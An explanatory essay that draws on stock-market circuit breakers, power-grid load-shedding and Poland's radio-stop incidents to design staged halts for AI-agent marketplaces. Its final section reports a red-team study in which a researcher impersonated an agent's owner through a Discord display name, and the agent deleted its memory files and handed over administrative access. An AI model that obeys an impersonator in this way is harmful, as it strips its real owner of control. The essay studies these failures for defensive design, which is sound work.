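A late choice like that can hurt the traders who helped prices recover. Suppose a trader bought a $100 share for $35 and sold it minutes later for $95. If the exchange canceled the purchase because $35 was 65 percent below the earlier price, but let the sale stand, the trader would owe a share they no longer had. A trader who expects this has good reason not to trade during the next crash. Exchanges have since set clearer rules in advance on which mistaken trades they will cancel. An agent marketplace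 would need similar rules, or sellers could not safely act on an order placed just before a halt.

### August 24, 2015: pauses that hid prices

The price bands themselves caused problems on August 24, 2015. US shares fell sharply at the opening, and the bands triggered more than a thousand pauses that day, most of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of stocks and trade like shares. The S&P 500 fell only about 5 percent, too little to trigger a market-wide halt.

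Normally, when a fund becomes cheaper than the stocks it holds, traders buy the fund and sell the stocks until the gap closes. That morning, many of the stocks had paused or not yet opened. Traders could not work out what a fund's holdings were worth or sell all of them, so many stopped trading the funds. Some funds then fell much further than their holdings, which set off more pauses.

Each trading pause removed a price that traders needed to value something else. Agents depend on one another in the same way. If a marketplace paused only the freight broker's agent, the dairy's agent could no longer quote a delivered price, and customers' agents might all switch to another dairy at once.

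One remedy is to delay a reopening auction when its price would fall outside a set range, and then widen the range. In March 2020, only some exchanges did this for funds. The MWCB Working Group found that trading in funds with such auctions was less likely to pause again soon after reopening.

### China, January 2016: four trading days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. A 5 percent fall in its main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first day under the rule, the index hit both limits, reaching the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7 it hit both again, and the market closed for the day 30 minutes after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

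The two limits were so close together that anyone who feared being shut out until the next day had to sell as soon as the market reopened. Something similar had already happened in the United States on October 27, 1997, when the Dow fell 350 points and trading stopped for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the index reached the second limit of 550 points, and the market closed early. The exchanges had set those limits in points, which shrank in percentage terms as share prices rose. The 350-point limit equaled a fall of about 5.4 percent when they proposed it, but only 4.5 percent by October. A fixed limit on the number of agents' messages or payments would go out of date even faster if the network were growing quickly.

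*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the breakers failed to stabilize the market and delayed its adjustment to new prices. However, Chinese shares kept falling that month without the breakers, so they were not the only cause of the fall.

### The magnet effect

When traders know what triggers a halt and expect one soon, they may rush to trade before it, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the effect arises without panic.

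An earlier version, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), sets out the main argument. Two groups of investors trade a single stock, and their opinions of its future differ. The market closes for the rest of the day if the price *S* falls to

*S* = (1 − *α*) *S*₀

where *S*₀ is the opening price and *α* is the permitted fall, such as 0.07.

Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of what the stock is worth to each group, weighted by the groups' wealth. If the stock is worth $100 to the optimists, who hold 90 percent of the wealth, and $80 to the pessimists, the price is about $98. The optimists borrow money to buy extra shares, which is reasonable as long as they can sell some when bad news arrives.

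Optimists who borrowed to buy shares can't sell once the market closes. A large enough loss would then leave them unable to repay their loans, so they must sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before the closure. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and will do so only at $80. The pessimists therefore set the closing price, even though they hold just a tenth of the wealth. Surprisingly, the breaker does more damage when pessimists hold less of the wealth. Here it lowers the price by $18, but if they held half the wealth, the price without a breaker would be $90 and the breaker would lower it by $10.

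The optimists foresee this and start selling as the price nears the limit. Their selling makes the price more volatile and the closure more likely. The effect is stronger early in the day, when a closure would keep them stuck in their positions for longer. The model also implies that anyone who chooses a limit using data from a period without a breaker will underestimate how often it would trigger, because the breaker itself changes how people trade.

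The model leaves out panic, computer failure and hidden information, the problems that breakers are supposed to address. It can therefore show the drawbacks of a halt but not whether the benefits outweigh them. Even in the model, a breaker makes very large daily price swings less likely. The 2017 paper also describes the opposing theory of Greenwald and Stein, who argued in 1991 that a pause can help the market work better by giving traders information they lack.

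Real trading broadly matches the model. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that the researchers studied S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility and trading volume rose as the market neared a halt. But a market close to a halt has also just fallen a long way, usually on bad news, and that alone makes prices volatile.

The evidence from China is also mixed. Individual Chinese stocks also have daily price limits, and *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that a market-wide halt could strengthen the pull of these limits. By one measure, the pull was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of the level that triggers the halt, though this result rests on a small group of stocks. In *The Magnet Effect of Circuit Breakers* (2018), Jian, Zhu and colleagues found that neither volatility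 nor the probability of a price fall rose in index futures as a halt approached, so they also looked for the effect in sudden price jumps.

### Four halts in March 2020

The current US breakers triggered for the first time in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. All four halts were at Level 1.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0 percent | −7.6 percent |
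| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6 percent | −9.5 percent |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2 percent | −12 percent |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8 percent | −5.2 percent |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did not draw prices toward the limit. It noted that the index kept falling after each halt and never reached 13 percent, so prices had settled at levels unrelated to either trigger. This is weak evidence against a magnet effect, because that effect concerns how quickly prices fall before a halt.

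*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study from the exchanges' industry association, offers better evidence. It used detailed trading records and found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. Afterward, on average, returns stabilized and trading became cheaper. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls seemed to speed up near the limit. Both findings could be true if buyers withdrew faster than sellers, though the magnet effect predicts a rush to trade rather than a withdrawal.

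The SEC was more cautious than the exchanges about whether the halts had calmed the market. In its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), it made the rules permanent because the halts had worked as designed and apparently done no harm. But it called the evidence on volatility inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little or no earlier trading for comparison. Prices also usually swing most at the opening and then settle, with or without a halt.

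*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found evidence of both calm and panic. Volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but more people bought the stocks that had fallen hardest. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunction as it approached the limits and would probably have been fine without the halts.

A mismatch between the futures and stock market limits may have made things worse. Before three of the halts, S&P 500 futures fell 5 percent overnight, which was CME's limit, and could not trade any lower. Sellers had to wait for the stock market to open or find something else to sell. CME widened its overnight limit to 7 percent that October. If two agent marketplaces had different limits, activity blocked in one could move to the other in the same way.

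### Circuit breakers for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for markets where AI agents trade with one another. The Google DeepMind researchers worry that a group of agents could develop abilities that none of its members has alone. The breakers would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. They would first raise fees or slow service for particular agents, and could go on to pause all non-essential activity. The paper proposes no numerical limits and does not test the idea.

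Reid and colleagues explain why limits on individual agents are not enough. Suppose an insurer cuts its price slightly and many customers' agents switch to it at once. The insurer raises its price in response, the agents all move to the next cheapest company, and the cycle repeats. Each agent behaves sensibly, and its operator sees nothing wrong. Only someone watching the whole market could detect the problem and slow the switching.

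If each agent has a spending limit of $500 an hour, 10,000 agents can together spend $5 million an hour without breaking a rule. But a limit on the total alone would let a single faulty agent use up everyone's allowance and stop the market. A marketplace therefore needs both, and the individual limits should take effect first, as price bands on individual stocks usually do before a market-wide halt.

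Whoever sets a shutdown threshold also has to choose what to measure. A limit of 1,000 orders a minute would stop trade in the rush before a holiday as readily as during a malfunction. Chen advises regulators to look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. For agents, the share of duplicate orders or failed payments would be a better guide than the number of orders, since neither share should rise just because business is good.

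Tomašev and colleagues would end a pause only after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. That is safer than restarting on a timer while the fault remains. But in Chen's model, investors sell more aggressively when they expect a longer closure. An indefinite pause could similarly make agents hurry more than a 15-minute one would. A marketplace could announce a fixed pause and extend it only with a stated reason. It would also have to define "non-essential" beforehand, because during a halt every operator would have a reason to call its own work essential.

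### Should the trigger be secret?

Reid and colleagues advise marketplaces to hide their triggers from participants so that agents cannot game them. Tomašev and colleagues would also withhold details of the monitoring from agents. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish the exact percentages that trigger a halt.

A published trigger could backfire if agents rush to act before the halt. Suppose a marketplace normally handles 600 payments a minute and pauses at 1,000. A fault raises the number to 850. If 200 healthy agents see the count and each sends a planned payment early, the total reaches 1,050 and the marketplace pauses, which the fault alone would not have caused. Agents may be more prone to this than people because they can watch the count constantly and many may run on the same model.

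Keeping the trigger secret would hide the exact threshold from agents but probably wouldn't remove their fear of a halt. They would still know that enough activity causes a pause, so they might start hurrying earlier. They could also find the trigger by experiment. An operator who knew only that it was between 500 and 1,500 payments a minute, and who could raise traffic at will, could narrow it to a range of about eight in seven tries. Drawing a new trigger at random each day would make such experiments nearly useless.

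Hiding the trigger only from agents would achieve little, since operators could include it in their agents' instructions. Hiding it from operators too makes it harder for them to prepare. In March 2020, NYSE opened its conference call before each halt because everyone could see the index approaching the 7 percent drop that would trigger it. With that much warning, an operator could get a driver to a cold store before its agents stopped. A secret trigger also makes it harder for a marketplace to prove that it did not halt trading to favor someone. To address that suspicion, the marketplace could publish a cryptographic commitment each morning, which fixes the trigger without revealing it, and disclose the trigger afterward.

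Whether a trigger should be secret depends on its purpose. A limit meant to prevent overload works best when it is public, because well-behaved agents can slow down before they reach it. A test for fraud or secret price-fixing loses its value once cheats know how to pass it. Reid and colleagues' advice concerns triggers on shared resources, where agents might take as much as they can while staying just below the limit. Even there, a published quota for each agent may work better than a hidden limit on the whole group.

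*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a model that a circuit breaker triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by price.

Marketplaces can also make rushing payments pointless with the waiting periods that Reid and colleagues suggest. If payments become final only after ten minutes and a halt stops every pending payment, an agent gains nothing by paying one minute before the halt. The trigger could then stay public, although an agent could still rush to send a message or document.

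### What exchanges have and open networks lack

Stock exchanges know who their members are. The SEC's order requires the exchanges to take part in every market-wide test, and participating member firms must report any halt messages they could not process. In an open agent network, however, one operator can get around any limit on individual agents by starting a thousand of them under different names. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a cryptographic identity linked to a verified legal owner.

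The exchanges also use the same index, the S&P 500, to decide when to halt trading. The MWCB Working Group compared it with eight alternatives and rejected futures and funds because a brief shortage of buyers could distort the price of a single product. It also recommended a second, independent calculation of the index. Agent networks have no equivalent index, because orders, messages and bookings have no common unit and each operator sees only its own agents' activity. A marketplace could build one from operators' reports, but a faulty operator could send false reports.

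Even the baseline for triggering a shutdown would be hard to choose. US exchanges measure a fall from the previous close, and Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* notes that the coordinated rules do not apply outside regular trading hours. Agents trade around the clock, so they have no close to measure from. A moving average like those used in price bands would suit them better, although a slowly growing fault would raise the average along with it.

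The SEC requires every exchange to follow the same halt rules. Without a regulator, an exchange that stayed open could take business from those that halted, so each would have a reason to wait for the others to halt first. Agent marketplaces would have the same incentive, and in an open network no authority could remove it.

Finally, a stock trade has to take place somewhere the halt covers. In 2010 the faulty program kept running through the five-second pause, but it could not trade those futures on CME until the pause ended. But if an agent marketplace closes, the grocery chain's agent can still deal directly with the dairy's agent. Even if a card network blocked their payments, they could agree on a delivery and pay later.

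## Automatic load-shedding in power grids

When a power grid runs short of electricity, automatic switches called relays detect the shortage and disconnect some customers so that the rest keep their supply. This process, called load-shedding, works within seconds across many companies, and nobody has to give permission at the time. Unlike stock exchanges, which halt together when a shared data feed sends them all a message, the relays don't need a message to act. A similar scheme could stop agents even when nobody can contact all their operators, provided the agents have something in common to measure.

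### How a relay detects a shortage

Mains electricity alternates at 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The frequency depends on how fast the generators in large power stations spin, and all of those on one grid spin in step. If a power station fails, the remaining generators briefly cover the gap by drawing on the energy of their rotation, which slows them down and lowers the frequency. Since the frequency falls almost equally across the whole grid, a relay in any substation can detect the shortage by measuring the frequency there.

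The initial speed of the fall is

*df/dt* = Δ*P* · *f*₀ / (2*H*)

where Δ*P* is the shortfall as a share of the system's capacity and *f*₀ is the normal frequency. *H* measures inertia. It is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the system's full capacity. The 2 is there because this energy depends on the square of the speed, so slowing the machines by 1 percent releases about 2 percent of it.

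With a 10 percent shortfall, a normal frequency of 50 Hz and an inertia constant *H* of 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.1 × 50 / 8 = 0.625 Hz a second. British relays start disconnecting load at 48.8 Hz, which the grid would reach in about 1.9 seconds if nothing else responded. In practice, reserve power usually slows or stops the fall. Wind and solar farms add little inertia, so the frequency falls faster in a grid that relies on them. Halving *H* would cut the 1.9 seconds to about one.

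### Why relays cut customers in stages

Fourteen local distribution companies carry electricity to British customers, and a common rulebook requires them to install these relays. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government, the regulator and the industry, gives the stages for England and Wales.

| Frequency | Demand cut at this stage | Total cut |
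|---|---|---|
| 48.80 Hz | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 48.75 Hz | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| 48.70 Hz | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| 48.60 Hz | 7.5 percent | 27.5 percent |
| 48.50 Hz | 7.5 percent | 35 percent |
| 48.40 Hz | 7.5 percent | 42.5 percent |
| 48.20 Hz | 7.5 percent | 50 percent |
| 48.00 Hz | 5 percent | 55 percent |
| 47.80 Hz | 5 percent | 60 percent |

Each stage cuts only part of the demand because a relay cannot determine how large a cut is needed. Cutting too much would leave the grid with surplus power and push the frequency up. With a 10 percent shortfall, the first stage halves the gap and the second closes it. The frequency then stops falling, so the later stages never trigger. The relays need no confirmation from one another because the frequency that triggers the cuts also shows whether they have worked.

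Shedding load in stages can cut off customers unnecessarily if the frequency falls faster than the relays can act. American relays typically take half a second. If the frequency were falling at 0.625 Hz a second, it would drop another 0.31 Hz in that time and pass the next four British triggers. Wider gaps between stages would prevent this but delay the later cuts. Britain chose faster cuts in 2007, when it raised its lowest trigger from 47.0 to 47.8 Hz.

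### Great Britain, August 9, 2019

At 4:52 p.m. lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire. The line recovered within a tenth of a second, but a wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators cut their output or disconnected. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, puts the loss at more than 1,130 megawatts (MW) within about a second in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020). The grid's frequency then fell so fast that outdated safety settings unnecessarily disconnected other small generators, removing another 350 to 430 MW. By then the grid had lost about 1,500 MW and had reserves to cover only 1,000 MW.

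The reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz, but about half a minute later more generators failed and the frequency dropped below 48.8 Hz. The first stage cut off 1.15 million customers, who had been using 892 MW, about 4 percent of demand. Within 200 milliseconds the frequency was back above 48.8 Hz, and within five minutes of the lightning strike it was normal. All the disconnected customers had power again within 45 minutes.

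The cut relieved the national network of only about 350 MW of demand, because some 550 MW of small generators went offline at about the same time. The relays had probably disconnected them along with their neighborhoods. Ofgem found that some of these generators had been supplying emergency power. Switches for agents could be more precise, since a service can refuse one credential and accept another. But a marketplace that blocked a whole company could also cut off agents that were helping, such as one canceling the company's duplicate orders.

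Local relays also have to be set correctly, and a wrong setting may go unnoticed until an emergency. One company disconnected 22 MW in Scotland by mistake because its relays were set to act too early. British rules let relays disconnect customers without permission, but companies must wait for the national operator's instruction before reconnecting them. Two companies in England reconnected customers without waiting, which could have lowered the frequency again, and they paid £1.5 million into an industry fund.

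The worst disruption was on the railways, although hardly any trains lost their electricity supply. Twenty-nine trains of two related types shut down because their software treated a supply frequency below 49 Hz as a fault. Drivers could restart only seven. The other 22 needed a technician with a laptop, and the train company had too few technicians nearby. Passengers had to leave 30 trains, including some stuck behind those that had shut down, and 371 services were canceled.

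According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020), the lock-out was meant to stop drivers from unknowingly restarting trains that had dangerous electrical faults, which the older software allowed. The manufacturer, Siemens, therefore made some faults impossible for drivers to clear, including low frequency. Unlike most of those faults, low frequency affects every train on the grid at once. Siemens has accepted that a brief dip should not have caused a permanent lock-out.

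A rule that a person must restart every stopped agent could fail in the same way. The rule makes sense when an agent stops because of a fault of its own. But if 10,000 healthy agents stop because a shared service is slow, their operators will not have enough staff to inspect them all.

### Texas, February 2021

A winter storm froze power stations and gas wells across Texas in February 2021. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the US federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid reliability standards (NERC), describes how close the state's grid came to collapse.

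Texas uses relays for sudden shortages and human operators for slower ones. Some large customers have agreed to be disconnected first, automatically, at 59.7 Hz. For everyone else, the first automatic stage cuts at least 5 percent of demand at 59.3 Hz, and the stages together cut at least 25 percent by 58.5 Hz. Before the frequency gets that low, the grid operator, ERCOT, can order local companies to disconnect customers.

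Shortly after midnight on February 15, generators began failing faster than ERCOT could compensate. ERCOT ordered 1,000 MW of load cut at 1:20 a.m. and another 1,000 MW at 1:45. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, the rules would have allowed generators to disconnect, and about 17,000 MW would have done so, possibly blacking out the whole grid. ERCOT ordered much larger cuts, and the frequency rose above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. By 2:00 it had ordered a total of 10,500 MW cut.

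The automatic stages cut only about 276 MW of demand that night because the frequency bottomed out at 59.304 Hz, just above the first trigger. Without ERCOT's orders, the frequency could have stayed between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, low enough to lose the generators but too high to start the automatic cuts. Those cuts might then have come too late. Together they could remove a quarter of demand, about 15,400 MW, which was less than the generation at risk.

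Agent networks could have a similar gap. Suppose a marketplace starts halting agents when its bank takes five seconds to respond, but the dairy's software disconnects from the bank after nine minutes of four-second responses. The dairy and many companies like it could disconnect before the marketplace halted any agents. Operators therefore need to compare their private safety settings with the shared ones.

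The outages that ERCOT ordered peaked at 20,000 MW and lasted nearly three days. Local power companies were supposed to rotate the outages so that nobody went without power for long, but they had planned for much smaller cuts. They had to keep power on for hospitals and other critical users, and to reserve circuits carrying a quarter of demand for automatic relays to cut if the frequency fell. That left too few circuits to rotate, so the companies also cut some of the reserved ones, which were then no longer available to the relays if the frequency fell again.

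More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The cuts saved the grid but left houses in an unsafe state, without heating in freezing weather.

The cuts also made the shortage worse. Gas wells and processing plants need electricity, and many power stations need their gas. Most of the gas facilities investigators surveyed were not on the list of protected users, because facilities had to apply to be included. When they lost power, less gas reached the power stations. Freezing weather was the main cause of the failures, and nobody knows how much the cuts added. Texas has since ordered officials to map which facilities the electricity supply depends on. Only gas facilities that have prepared for extreme weather can now get protection.

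### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

Load-shedding is designed for a grid that has too little power. In Spain the problem was that voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, was too high. Frequency is nearly the same across a grid, but voltage varies from place to place, and companies have to control it locally. Heavily loaded lines and most customers' equipment lower it, while lightly loaded lines raise it.

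Power in the Spanish grid began to swing back and forth about half an hour before the blackout. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that the grid operator calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, among other measures, but this raised the voltage. Power plants then started disconnecting to protect themselves, some at voltages they should have withstood. Many of these plants had been holding the voltage down, so each disconnection made others more likely.

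Wind and solar plants supplying about 2,000 MW disconnected in three steps between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17. The loss of supply brought the frequency down, and at 12:33:19 relays in Spain and Portugal began cutting off customers. The blackout was complete five seconds later. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, both countries lost all of their demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

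The relays operated as designed, but disconnecting customers raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that the blackout would have happened even if the relays had not acted. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, recommends that emergency schemes also respond to fast changes in voltage. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), maintained that its defenses worked as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind. The company has an interest in saying so because Spain's markets regulator opened an investigation into it in April 2026.

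More time would not have saved the grid either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe. Higher inertia, a larger *H* in the formula, slows the fall in frequency but does not control voltage.

Another automatic defense did work. At 12:33:21 protective devices cut the main lines to France, and the disturbance hardly spread beyond the border. Portugal's grid collapsed because it was so closely tied to Spain's, even though Portuguese renewable plants helped to control voltage and none disconnected before 12:33:18. A well-run agent marketplace could fail in the same way if it kept accepting requests from a badly run one.

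To restart the Spanish and Portuguese grids, operators used the connection to France, which Red Eléctrica calls crucial to the recovery, and power stations that can start without outside electricity. Each of these stations supplied a small area, called a black-start island, and the operators then connected the islands. Power Peak Digest reports that some early attempts failed. Portugal's whole transmission grid was back at 00:22 the next day, and Spain's at 04:00. After a complete halt, an agent network would also have to restart in order, beginning with the services that check identities and issue credentials, because the agents cannot work without them.

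### What agents could measure

Frequency suits load-shedding because every relay can measure it and it is hard to falsify. Britain's frequency fell to 48.8 Hz only after the grid lost nearly 2,000 MW of generation. Agents have no signal common to all of them, but those that use the same service can detect some of its problems.

| Signal | Who can measure it without a message | How an agent could manipulate it | What it would miss |
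|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time at a shared service | Every agent that uses the service | Flood the service with requests | A few harmful requests |
| Share of requests that fail | The service; each agent sees only its own failures | Send requests designed to fail | Harmful actions that succeed |
| Total spending | The bank or marketplace | Pay itself back and forth | Leaks and other harm that costs nothing |

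Waiting time, which depends on queue length, is the closest equivalent to grid frequency. If a bank can process 100 payment requests a second and receives 125, the wait grows by (125 − 100) / 100 = 0.25 seconds every second. As with frequency, a larger imbalance makes the wait change faster. But only that bank's users can observe the wait, and a faulty bank could slow its responses to one company and not to others.

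Waiting time is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the bank normally receives 80 requests a second. An attacker who adds 45 more a second would create a five-second wait within 20 seconds, which could stop competitors' agents if they are set to halt at that wait. Charging a small fee per request, or limiting how many requests each verified operator can send, would make this harder. If the trigger is public, agents may also rush to pay before it is reached, as traders may rush to trade before a market halt.

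An agent could also ignore the signal and get faster service once the others stop. Electricity customers cannot opt out of load-shedding this way, because the network companies own the relays that disconnect them. The bank should likewise enforce the shutdown by refusing requests from agents that are supposed to stop.

### A staged halt for agents

Suppose the companies on a marketplace agree with the bank on these stages:

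| Waiting time at the bank | Agents that stop | Their usual requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Those that buy stock ahead of need | 30 |
| 10 seconds | Those that place ordinary new orders | 25 |
| 20 seconds | Those that complete accepted orders | 15 |
| No automatic stop | Those that direct loaded trucks, keep medicines cold or cancel payments | 10 |

A fault makes some of the agents that place ordinary orders send 45 duplicate requests a second, which raises the total from 80 to 125. After 20 seconds, the wait reaches five seconds, and the bank starts refusing requests from the agents that buy ahead. This brings the total down to 95 a second, just below what the bank can handle, and the queue of 500 requests clears in 100 seconds.

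The scheme has prevented the bank from being overloaded, but it has stopped only healthy agents. The bank is still paying for duplicate orders placed by the faulty ones. In a power shortage, reducing almost any customer's use helps the grid, but the duplicate orders will continue until the faulty agents are stopped, so someone has to use the time gained to find and stop them.

If the fault doubles to 90 duplicates a second before anyone does so, the total rises to 140. After another 25 seconds, the wait reaches ten seconds and the bank stops all the agents that place ordinary orders, including the faulty ones. Only 25 requests a second remain, and the queue clears in about 13 seconds. Trucks keep moving, cancellations still get through, and the agents that complete accepted orders never have to stop. If they did, they would need time to stop in a controlled way, for example by sending a truck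 to a cold store.

The scheme works badly if a protected agent is at fault, because it would stop the other agents first. The bank should therefore cap the protected agents' requests somewhat above their usual number.

Choosing which agents to protect is harder than setting the triggers. If too many count as critical, the rest are halted for longer, as happened with power cuts in Texas. Protecting too few is also dangerous. For example, if the freight broker's agent keeps running but the dairy's ordering agent, which has the delivery address, has stopped, the driver is stranded. Operators would have to find out which other agents their critical ones depend on and protect those too, or arrange for a person to take over. That is difficult when sub-agents belong to companies the operators have never dealt with.

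Agents should restart in the reverse order, a few at a time, and only once the waiting time has fallen to a set level below the one that stopped them. Without that gap, agents could stop and start repeatedly around the trigger. The British trains' original design used such a gap, with their power equipment stopping below 49 Hz and restarting only above 49.5 Hz. Even when the waiting time is low, someone has to confirm that the fault is gone before agents restart. If the agents that buy ahead had returned while the original 45 duplicates a second were still arriving, the bank would have had to stop them again 20 seconds later. Once the fault is confirmed gone, the bank could readmit healthy agents in batches without inspecting each one.

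Unfinished work could also overload the bank. If the agents that buy ahead stop for an hour and save all their requests, 108,000 will be waiting. With all agents running normally, the bank can handle only 20 extra requests a second, so the backlog would take 90 minutes to clear. Operators should discard any purchase requests they no longer need.

### Dangers that the signal does not show

An agent that reveals a customer's secrets in a single message or makes a few large fraudulent payments does not cause a queue. OpenAI's agents overloaded their package server in July 2026, but a smaller group could have shared stolen credentials there without slowing anything.

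As in Spain, the response could make the problem worse. Suppose each agent that the bank refuses retries, sending ten times as many requests as before. The first stage was meant to remove 30 requests a second, but the bank now has to refuse 300. If refusing a request takes a fifth of the work of processing a payment, those refusals use as much capacity as 60 payments. The wait keeps growing, and the later stages stop more agents, which may also start retrying.

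A marketplace could guard against this by checking after each stage whether the wait has started to fall. If it hasn't, stopping more agents may not help, so the software should alert staff before continuing. Staff could then send a halt message that names the faulty agents.

The marketplace could also watch for duplicate orders or unusual data transfers, much as ENTSO-E wants emergency schemes to respond to voltage as well as frequency. These signals would reveal some faults that waiting time does not, but each added trigger gives an attacker another way to stop healthy agents.

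## False stop signals: the 2023 Polish railway attack

In 2023, trains in Poland responded to an emergency radio signal, called radio-stop, that was easier to fake than the frequency power-grid relays respond to. Anyone with a suitable transmitter could send it. The signal applies the brakes on every train in range, whichever company runs it, much as a halt message might stop the agents of many operators at once.

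At about 11:30 p.m. on August 25, 2023, false signals stopped more than 20 trains near Szczecin, in northwestern Poland. Traffic resumed about two and a half hours later, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. More false signals followed in other regions. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the weekend.

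Some railway staff reportedly heard the Russian national anthem on their radios, and the domestic security agency began an investigation. Police then arrested two men, one of them a police officer, over three of the signals sent on Sunday. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) cites a cybersecurity website's view that the incidents were most likely a prank. The attack took so little skill that either a hostile state or a prankster could have carried it out.

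### Why the trains obeyed any sender

PKP PLK, the company that manages Poland's national rail network, defended the signal. Its president, Ireneusz Merchel, said in a statement carried by Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK* that access was open because of the radios' analog technology. Open access also has a safety benefit, because a driver who sees a car on a crossing can stop every approaching train without a password or knowing which companies run them.

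Merchel credited the signal with preventing many dangerous events. A false stop usually delayed passengers by between less than a minute and 15 minutes. He added that false signals were fairly common, and an audit by Poland's state audit office covered the disruption they caused between 2020 and 2023. It is reasonable to tolerate a few false stops to prevent collisions, provided that abuse stays rare and stopping is safe.

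Neither condition held in Wrocław. From March 2024, someone repeatedly used the signal to stop trains on the city's bridges, where a stopped train may not be safe, although it usually is on open track. It took until April 2025, and the cooperation of several security services, the police and the radio regulator, to catch a 57-year-old man in the act. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, the account by the domestic security agency (ABW), describes a risk of a large-scale disaster, whereas Merchel had insisted that false signals never affected safety.

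### A slow and partial replacement

After the August attack, Merchel promised to replace the analog radios faster. He estimated the total cost at about 200 million zlotys, much of which the train companies would have to pay. The government then required PKP PLK to report its progress monthly and asked the defense ministry for help in detecting false signals. In January 2025, the infrastructure ministry told parliament that PKP PLK was replacing 500 old radio sets with sets that could handle a signal that was harder to imitate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). But PKP PLK had not begun studying such a signal, and the train companies would have to accept it.

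The old system can disappear completely only when GSM-R, a digital radio network, replaces it. The first lines switched in December 2025, and more sections followed in early 2026. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową* (2026) puts the network's coverage at about 1,500 km. The full project covers about 14,000 km. In January 2025 the ministry could give no completion date because PKP PLK was in mediation with its contractor, and in June 2026 PKP PLK was still seeking bids to build or finish radio sites.

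Agent operators would face the same difficulty if they introduced signed halt messages gradually. As long as some operators can send only unsigned messages, the others have to accept them, so an attacker can send an unsigned one. Refusing unsigned messages after a fixed date would prevent this, but any operator that missed the date could no longer call a halt.

A drawback of digital radio is that its emergency call alerts drivers but does not apply the brakes, as Pawlik (2018) explained in *Wyzwania eksploatacyjne przejścia od radia analogowego do radia cyfrowego*, a presentation for Poland's Railway Institute. The designers of the European standard had rejected automatic braking across an area because it could strand trains on bridges or in tunnels, would disrupt traffic and would require changes to every locomotive. Poland is therefore replacing an automatic stop that anyone can trigger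 with an alert that relies on each driver to brake.

Pawlik proposed a separate braking system that would track each train, brake only those in the danger area and exempt places where stopping is unsafe. A halt on agents could use the same idea, but someone would have to know what every agent was doing.

### An agent that trusted a display name

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in AI agents. They gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands and edit their own instructions. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

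One researcher asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users, and it refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused again. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash could not see the earlier conversation and treated the researcher as its owner. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, change its name and hand over administrative access.

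It is less clear whether Ash shut down. Shapira and colleagues list a system shutdown among the orders it obeyed, but the caption to their screenshot mentions only preparations for one. Either way, the loss of Ash's files and of its owner's control was serious.

The study shows that this attack can work but doesn't establish how often. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded. The agents' software was also at an early stage and failed often in ordinary use. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent ID to the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without such an ID.

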